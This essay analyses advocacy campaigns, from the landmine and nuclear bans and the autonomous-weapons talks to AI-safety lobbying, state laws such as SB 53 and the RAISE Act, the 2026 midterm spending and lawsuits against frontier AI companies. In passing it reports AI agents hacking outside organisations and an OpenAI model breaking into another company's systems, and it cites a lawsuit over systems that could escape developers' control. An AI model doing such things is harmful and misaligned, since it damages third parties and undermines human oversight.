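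The ban may also have influenced countries that never joined. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) describes how the United States produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave more money for clearance than any other country. It transferred none until 2024, when it sent some to Ukraine. The treaty can't have started this restraint, because the United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years earlier. Advocacy may still have helped, since a Vietnam veterans' group that co-founded the campaign had lobbied for the export ban.

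Other non-members have not shown the same restraint. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army has used them every year since the campaign's researchers began reporting in 1999. Twelve non-members remain on the campaign's list of producers, although only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing mines.

Members have broken the rules too. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by 2008 and still hasn't. Thailand has accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their border, which Cambodia denies. Armed groups, which can't join the treaty, used mines in ten member countries between mid-2024 and October 2025. More than 50 members lack adequate laws to punish people who break the ban. The campaign's researchers make breaches more likely to be exposed, but a government that ignores them loses little except its reputation.

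It is harder to tell how much safer people are. Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, while clearance teams were at work and fewer armies were laying mines. The total has since risen, reaching 6,929 in 2025, the highest since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines.

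The total is a poor measure of whether governments obey the treaty, because it includes people injured by old mines and other leftover explosives. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, together just over half the world's total. Neither country has joined the treaty. Casualties in Syria rose by more than 50% after the Assad government fell, because civilians were returning to mined land. More worrying, casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

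Clearing mines reduces danger more directly than the rest of the treaty's work, and it continues. In 2025, teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from MAG, a British mine-clearance charity.

### The European withdrawals

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April. All five countries border Russia, and they cited its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason for leaving. The treaty requires six months' notice. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawals in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. These were the treaty's first withdrawals. Lebanon has since joined, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026)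 puts the membership at 162, down from a peak of 166.

Ukraine couldn't leave in the same way, because the treaty doesn't let a country withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this either, but they had no way to make it comply. There are increasing signs that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines, though the scale is unclear.

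At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. ICBL-CMC calls other members' response "relatively muted". Criticism is almost the only penalty for leaving, and governments considering withdrawal can now see that the first five countries to leave received little of it.

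The effects may spread beyond the five countries. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines, which they could supply to others. In December 2025, the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that removed geographic limits on American mine use and left decisions to senior commanders. The United States could make this change by memo because it had never joined the treaty, whereas a member must at least give notice and answer to the other governments before it withdraws.

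### A nuclear ban without nuclear-armed states

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in Australia in 2007, borrowed much from the landmine campaign. Three governments held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, which moved the discussion away from deterrence. The UN General Assembly then convened negotiations that no single country could block. In July 2017, 122 governments voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all of their allies boycotted the talks. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against the treaty.

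The older treaties limited nuclear weapons because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their own. ICAN's supporters expected the new treaty to work by stigmatizing the weapons, which didn't require the nuclear-armed states to sign. Once most of the world had declared nuclear weapons illegal, as it had with chemical weapons, banks might stop lending to the companies that make them, and voters in allied countries might object to hosting them. Governments would then find the weapons more expensive and more embarrassing to keep.

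There is some evidence that campaigns for weapons treaties may have influenced investors. In 2018 ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing social changes, including international ones. But other investors can buy the shares, and the companies' main customers are governments that have shown no sign of cancelling orders. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024, more than in 2023.

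Critics also object that stigma affects some governments more than others. A protest movement can embarrass the British government, while the Russian and Chinese governments can suppress one, so the treaty might weaken some countries' deterrents and leave their opponents' intact. Supporters can cite American restraint over landmines as proof that a ban can influence a country that rejects it, but the comparison is weak because no American government believed that the country's survival depended on landmines.

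So many armies had landmines that a treaty without the largest powers could still lead to the destruction of millions of mines. Only nine countries own nuclear weapons, and none of them has joined the nuclear ban, so its members had no weapons to dismantle. The ban gives its members another legal reason not to acquire nuclear weapons, but most had already promised not to in an earlier treaty.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

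The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched in 2013 and called for a ban on autonomous weapons before they were in wide use, as the campaigners against blinding lasers had done. CCW members began discussing these weapons the following year. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of an agreement.

The campaign's level of support depends on what governments have agreed to. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding agreement in general, but only 76 that wanted to start negotiating from the experts' text. Of those 76, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority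 of its members but far from consensus. Support seems to shrink as the request becomes more specific, much as far fewer people signed a petition than said they would.

The experts finished their work in early September. The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) called the result a breakthrough, but the text was non-binding, and members still had to decide what to do with it at a November review conference.

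Halfway through that conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave the campaign's latest count. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 states more cautiously as supporting a binding agreement or being open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent.

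In talks that ended on 21 November, the members agreed to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an agreement, and to decide only afterwards whether it would be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" instead, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Switzerland, which held the presidency, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Stop Killer Robots called the decision watered down.

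After twelve years of talks, all 128 members, including the United States and Russia, have accepted that there should be a text of some kind. But the same countries can block a binding agreement in 2028, as they did in 2026. They have also taken an active part in the drafting, and a country can spend years weakening a text it expects to reject. Automated Decision Research found that Russia spoke more often than any other country at the experts' meeting in March 2026, and that eight of the 26 most active countries opposed a binding agreement.

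Supporters could leave the CCW, as the landmine campaign did and as campaigners against cluster munitions did ten years later. The General Assembly vote suggests they would have enough governments to adopt a treaty by majority. Such a treaty would probably do more than the nuclear ban, because dozens of armies can afford armed drones and the countries that joined would have something to give up. But it would not bind the countries furthest ahead, and members might leave if they faced such weapons on their own borders.

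### Who decides which weapons become causes

Many weapons never become the subject of a large campaign. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied why in research that led to her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). She surveyed and interviewed people who worked on protecting civilians to learn which organisations they considered important. She found that a few well-connected organisations act as gatekeepers, including Human Rights Watch and the ICRC in arms control. Smaller groups, donors and governments take an issue seriously once these organisations adopt it, and issues they decline usually stay obscure. They choose issues partly by how much harm a weapon does, but also by whether the issue fits their existing work, who else is promoting it and whether they think they can win.

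In 2009 four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, but large organisations showed little interest in autonomous weapons for the next three years. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. A global campaign launched five months later, and governments were discussing the subject in Geneva by May 2014. Support from large organisations had changed much more than the technology had, which suggests that their backing helped put the subject on the agenda. However, American drone strikes had also become controversial in the meantime, so these organisations may have been responding to existing public concern.

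By contrast, a coalition has campaigned against depleted uranium ammunition since 2003 without comparable backing. Scientists disagree about how much this ammunition harms civilians, which may explain the gatekeepers' reluctance better than their relations with other groups do.

Comparing campaigns is harder if Carpenter is right that leading organisations prefer causes they think they can win. The well-known campaigns will then have a better record than advocacy as a whole, and some of their success will come from their choice of cause.

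### Campaign skill or military value

The landmine campaign had a treaty after five years, whereas the autonomous weapons campaign has only a promise of more drafting after thirteen. Skill is unlikely to explain the difference, because the ICRC and Human Rights Watch both support the autonomous weapons campaign, and its leaders could learn from everything the landmine campaigners had tried.

The weapons' military value explains much better which countries joined. Governments readily gave up blinding lasers, which they hardly needed. Many gave up landmines, but several countries with large armies didn't. No country has given up nuclear weapons because of the 2017 treaty. The European withdrawals fit the same explanation, since the five countries had become more likely to have to fight Russia, while the landmine treaty and the campaign behind it hadn't changed. Norway also borders Russia and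 has stayed in the treaty, so governments facing a similar threat can reach different decisions.

Governments agreed to regulate landmines in Geneva in May 1996 and to ban them in Oslo in September 1997. The military value of mines had not changed, so it can't explain the shift. The difference was a new forum in which the least willing countries had no veto. Choosing that forum took skill and a Canadian foreign minister willing to displease his country's most important ally.

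Campaigners can also influence how useful a weapon appears. A study of 26 conflicts, published by the ICRC in 1996, concluded that antipersonnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, told President Bill Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible. This gave hesitant governments an answer to objections from their own generals. Clinton still didn't sign the treaty, because serving commanders told him they needed mines in Korea.

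Campaigners will find it harder to make that argument about autonomous weapons. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, notes that armies are already using the technology in combat, and they learn more about what it can do in each war. By 2028, when the drafting is due to end, more armies will probably have bought such weapons and trained soldiers to depend on them. Campaigners against blinding lasers never had to ask an army to give up a weapon it had learned to fight with.

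## The record of AI advocacy in legislatures, elections and courts

A single government can block a weapons treaty that needs consensus, but a national or state law on AI needs only a majority of legislators and, in the United States, usually the signature of a governor or president. Such a law binds companies that never agreed to it, so legislation is the most direct way for a group that can't enforce rules itself to have them enforced. But most attempts to change a law fail, whoever makes them.

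### How often lobbying changes policy

Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues asked randomly chosen lobbyists in the United States what issues they were working on, then followed those issues for four years. They reported in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) that policy didn't change at all on roughly 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it usually changed a lot. It is therefore fairly ordinary for an advocacy group to have nothing to show after two years, and its record may look quite different after one successful month.

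Money predicted success only weakly, partly because rich and poor organisations often end up on the same side. Another reason is that existing policy already reflects what powerful groups won in the past, so they often need only to defend it. Money may therefore have mattered a great deal before the period the researchers studied.

In 2023, almost no laws anywhere dealt specifically with frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Advocates who wanted rules had to change the status quo, which the companies usually only had to preserve.

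The companies also had better access to officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI with senior officials in the European Commission's published records for 2023. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. In 2025 it estimated that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union, about a third more than two years earlier.

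These figures measure access, not influence. Officials may meet companies because they need technical information, and a company that keeps asking for meetings may be failing to persuade them. In late 2023 France, Germany, Italy and some leading European AI companies opposed binding rules for the most capable models, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, included such rules.

### What followed the open letters

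In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced a new AI company less than four months later.

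The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, took a different approach that May, publishing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which was easy to do because it didn't commit them to anything.

Governments moved quickly in the eight months after the first letter. The White House obtained the first voluntary commitments from companies in July 2023. In October, President Joe Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November. But President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

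OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months before the first letter, and it would probably have drawn governments' attention to AI without any letters. The letters may have had more effect on which dangers governments discussed. The British summit concentrated on catastrophic risks, which few ministers had talked about a year earlier. It might have focused on jobs or misinformation if hundreds of prominent scientists hadn't just warned about extinction.

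In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence made a more ambitious request. It called for a prohibition on developing AI far more capable than people until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. A year later Congress had not passed one. The statement's clearest result so far is attention, although some people who want a court to stop AI development are now asking for something similar.

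### California's veto and its narrower law

AI safety groups first came close to winning a strict law in California. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. The attorney general could have sued violators, and penalties for violations that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

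AI companies were divided over the bill. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported it, recounts that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to favor it after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Those changes removed a proposed new agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Both houses passed the bill with these concessions.

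Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, after advocates had persuaded a majority of legislators to pass it. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, and could miss smaller models used in dangerous ways. Companies had lobbied him heavily, and several members of Congress from his own party had urged a veto.

Newsom then appointed a group of academics to advise him, and their report recommended transparency. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which followed much of the report's advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Large developers must now publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn about such risks. SB 53 does not include the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits. According to Project Liberty,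 which covers technology policy in its newsletter, the fine for one violation cannot exceed $1 million.

SB 53 kept only part of the earlier bill, but it requires companies to comply with the plans they publish, which makes some of their voluntary promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own plan called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the plan. A year earlier, the accusation could have threatened only OpenAI's reputation, but under SB 53 the group could take it to the attorney general, who alone can seek a fine.

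But the law lets companies decide what their plans contain. They can also change a plan if they publish the new version and explain why. California could punish a company for ignoring a promise to pause, but it couldn't stop the company from deleting that promise first, as Anthropic did with its commitment in February 2026. The chemical industry's code had a similar weakness when its members set their own targets.

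### New York's smaller fines

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its main authors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, a former software engineer. They wanted to prohibit companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

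Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law resembles SB 53. It no longer prohibits the release of a dangerous model, and the maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million. But it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

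| | What advocates or sponsors sought | What survived | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, audits, a shutdown capability and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Nothing, after the veto | The attorney general would have | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% |
| SB 53, California | Disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Most of it | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
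| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Safety plans and incident reports | The attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Act rules for general-purpose models, European Union | Binding duties to assess and reduce serious risks | Those duties | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

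The size of the fine matters because it is part of L, the company's loss, in the condition g ≤ pL. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose one of them could save $5 million by skipping tests it had promised to run. California could fine it at most $1 million for a single violation, so the company would come out $4 million ahead even if the state were certain to find out. Under the EU's rules, the fine could be €15 million. If a euro is treated as equal to a dollar, the company would have reason to run the tests once the chance of such a fine was at least one in three.

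A company may fear the publicity of a prosecution more than the fine, and fines for several violations would add up. The American laws also give officials new information, which may help them write stricter rules later. Even so, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which SB 53's strictest duties begin to apply. Both states enacted binding rules on frontier AI companies only after the sponsors had accepted penalties the companies could easily afford.

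### Europe postpones part of its law

European advocates, by contrast, already had a strict law and needed to keep it. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements were to apply in stages. Rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to take effect in August 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main obligations. The Commission proposed a shorter delay that November, and the European Parliament and member states agreed to it in 2026. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028, a year longer than before. Civil society groups had opposed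 the changes.

This open letter seems to have achieved far more than the one asking AI laboratories to pause, though it had only about one signature for every 700 on the pause letter. The executives' request was easier to grant, because a government gives up little by delaying a law and nobody had begun to benefit from the rules. The technical standards for complying with the rules were also late, so the Commission might have postponed them without any letter.

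The delay didn't cover the duties of companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which might cost the company much more than a fine. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), Euronews has reported that the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations, though lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The companies would have been free to ignore the same questions from campaign groups.

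### Blocking a ban on state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely pointless. The Senate first reduced it to five years and limited it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funding, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it (The Markup, 2025).

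AI safety groups had campaigned against the ban, but so had child-safety organisations, musicians worried about imitations of their voices, and state officials from both parties. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, wrote afterwards, "This is how you take on big tech!" Safety groups may have been a minor part of this alliance, since senators listen to governors, and governors had a strong interest of their own in defending their states' powers.

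The Senate's opposition to the ban was also weaker than the near-unanimous vote suggests. An attempt at compromise had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove it once he was sure to lose. Supporters tried again that winter to add a ban to the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. An order can't repeal a state law, but it can discourage states from passing one. Congress has since considered draft legislation that would set federal safety rules in exchange for limits on state law.

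The defeat of the ban is the advocates' clearest legislative victory. It fits Baumgartner and colleagues' findings because the advocates were, for once, defending the status quo. The ban's supporters needed a majority in both houses, so the advocates could block it with enough doubtful senators. The vote itself made nothing safer, but without it there might have been no state laws left.

### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

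Both sides of the argument over AI regulation then tried to influence who was elected to the next Congress. They worked mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with the candidate. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among its other large donors.

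Public First only partly fits the category of advocacy group. It said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) traces $20 million of that to Anthropic. A frontier AI company therefore supplied a quarter of the money for a campaign to regulate frontier AI companies, including its rivals. Public First's positions also overlap with those of Leading the Future, which told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act, although it had spent about $8 million against Bores, who helped write the act.

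Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, and his Democratic primary in June became the most expensive contest between the two networks. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent to stop him. He came second to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future could claim that it had punished Bores for writing an AI law, but Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the same law. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that the advertising mainly seems to have made Bores better known. Lasher had been the favourite, and Fortune (2026) reports that he also had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. It is therefore hard to find much effect of AI money on either side. In an article posted by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, the head of a technology trade group said of Public First's attempts to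 present the result positively, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." Brad Carson, a leader of Public First, said in the same article that he would welcome another such fight because this one had made AI safety more prominent.

Winning a particular seat may matter less to donors than frightening other politicians. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that whichever side won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates". A super PAC threatens to penalize politicians for voting for or against regulation, and the threat works only if they believe its money can defeat them.

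### What the win rates show

In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), published the next morning, reports that technology super PACs spent $250 million and that the side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. In those twelve races, they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

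These totals combine AI and cryptocurrency industry money, with crypto accounting for about $170 million of the $250 million. Crypto companies spent over $64 million in one race, trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. That defeat accounts for most of the $74.7 million. The AI groups spent only about $7 million in White's nine losses. Stan puts all spending by AI super PACs at $79 million, across 68 seats.

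Most of those seats were safe. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses the crypto network Fairshake to show how safe seats can inflate a success rate. A Fairshake spokesman pointed to victories in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. But Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, and only ten of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who don't need them.

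Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, most of it on safe seats. It spent heavily in only one competitive race, backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The table lists AI groups' spending in competitive general-election contests that White and Stan describe, including earlier spending in the same candidates' primaries.

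| Group | Race | Candidate it favoured | Amount | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | $4.1 million to $4.8 million | Lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Public First | Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |
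| Public First | Alabama, 2nd district | Rhett Marques, Republican | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Public First | Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | $263,000, in the primary | Won |
| Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | North Carolina, 1st district | Don Davis, Democrat | $612,000, against his opponent | Won |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, Senate | Four Republicans | About $2 million | Lost all four |

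Both Democrats in the table won and all but one of the Republicans lost. The candidates' party explains these results better than their views on AI or the network that supported them. Public First won with a Democrat in Colorado and lost with a Republican in Alabama. Leading the Future might have done much better if the candidate it spent the most on had been a Democrat.

Advocates still claimed the election as a victory. Kleinman (2026), the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, responded with *The pro-human movement is winning*. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), points out that a third group, Tomorrow Together, won all six races in which it spent money, but says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. Because the party they mostly agree with swept the election, advocacy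 groups can easily exaggerate their influence.

The industry's losses may matter more than the advocates' wins. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the super PACs were changing their tactics as voters in both parties turned against them. A legislator who had avoided AI regulation for fear of a $10 million advertising campaign now has less reason to avoid it, whether or not AI decided any race.

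### Data centres and the problem of credit

Voters sent their strongest message about AI on the day of the congressional elections, when they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, by Stan's count. Unlike petitions, many of these votes imposed binding restrictions immediately.

Democratic candidates had noticed the anger. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, found 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding the industry to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) argues that this is good evidence of public feeling, because campaigns test a message carefully before they pay to run it. That seems right, but the advertisements most often connected technology companies with the cost of living or with corruption in Washington, and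 only some warned about the dangers of AI itself.

In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the figure doesn't separate voters worried about their electricity bills from those worried about human extinction. Larger shares said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. These results fit the Social Change Lab's trial, in which participants were far more willing to act over environmental damage than over extinction.

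Groups that had spent years warning about catastrophe can't easily take credit for a vote against a data centre over its noise and water use, but they may get part of what they want from it. Frontier models need a lot of computing power, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres. If those projects stopped, AI development might slow more than it would under SB 53, but the gain would be much smaller if companies built them in another state or country, just as a moratorium achieves less when laboratories that ignore it take over the abandoned work.

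Hashim argues that AI wasn't the deciding issue for most voters, but that the election will determine what happens to AI. He expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That is plausible, since Democrats have called AI a priority and will need fewer Republican votes. But Trump would still have to sign the bill, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it. If Congress passes such a law, it will be difficult to separate the effect of advocacy from the effects of the president's unpopularity and electricity prices.

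### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026, nine days after the election, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. The four non-profits, which had not won such a ban from any legislature, want an order barring the companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

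The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under this law, but a judge can order a company to stop the practice. Bot Mutiny, a blog whose writer examined the complaint, lists five practices that it describes as unlawful:

- AI systems improving themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
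- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

The non-profits first have to show that they are entitled to sue, because the Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms of AI. This is a promising argument in California, whose Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a medical association in 2023. An earlier plaintiff failed at this stage in a federal court,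 where the requirements are different. According to *Hunt v. OpenAI* (Midpage, 2025), an AI safety advocate in Hawaii wanted to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company had adopted safety measures. The judge found that he lacked standing but allowed him to amend most of his claims.

Next, the plaintiffs have to connect the companies' conduct to a legal wrong. In the closest recent case, environmental groups sued the oil company Exxon over plastic waste, and they too combined a public nuisance claim with one under the Unfair Competition Law. In September 2025 a federal judge let the nuisance claim proceed because the groups had adequately alleged that Exxon foresaw the harm, but he found their unfair-competition claim inadequate and gave them 30 days to amend it (Bloomberg Government, *Exxon Must Defend Sierra Club’s California Nuisance Lawsuit*, 2025).

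The importance of foresight may explain why the AI complaint quotes the companies' leaders so heavily. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about one in four, and Altman predicted in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Such remarks have helped companies look responsible, but in court they could help prove that the companies knew the risks.

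Exxon is also an easier target because its opponents could point to plastic already on beaches, as the order from the Northern District of California (2025) describes. The AI plaintiffs can point to hacked websites, but the catastrophe that would justify stopping all frontier development hasn't happened. A judge might order a company to prevent further hacking but refuse to do anything about superintelligence.

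SB 53 could also become an obstacle to the plaintiffs' unfairness claim. Under California case law, a court can't call a practice unfair if the legislature has permitted it. The companies may argue that by telling them how to report on frontier models, the state has accepted that they will build them. The plaintiffs can reply that requiring a report on an activity is different from permitting it. Advocates who settled for a disclosure law in 2025 may not have expected this argument.

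No court had ruled on the lawsuit by mid-November, and none of the companies had filed a response. A judge seems unlikely to order all five companies to stop, since that would mean deciding a question of national policy that Congress has so far avoided. The case could still help the plaintiffs if they lose, because if it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, they could ask the companies for internal documents about safety, which no advocacy group can otherwise demand.

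### What happened after states sued

Attorneys general don't have to prove that they lost money, and they can seek penalties that private groups can't. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. The state wants up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, 2026). If a court found 100,000 violations, the total could reach $1 billion, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

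On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight while the case continued. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the motion as undecided. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, seeking financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values. The proposed order resembles what the Statement on Superintelligence had requested a year earlier, but it comes from officials who can ask a judge to enforce it.

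After Florida's filing, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had additional safeguards. In 2023, more than 30,000 signatures had failed to produce a pause at any leading company. The threat of an injunction probably influenced OpenAI's decision, but the company had other reasons to pause. One of its models had broken into another AI company's systems in July, and prominent people were publicly calling for a slowdown that September. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these mattered most, or check exactly what it stopped doing.

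Companies can also use the courts to weaken laws that advocates have won. SpaceX's AI division is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the constitutional right to free speech. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers fear an appeals court could undermine disclosure rules across the country. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act depend mainly on disclosure, so a broad ruling could remove much of what advocates gained in two years of lobbying.

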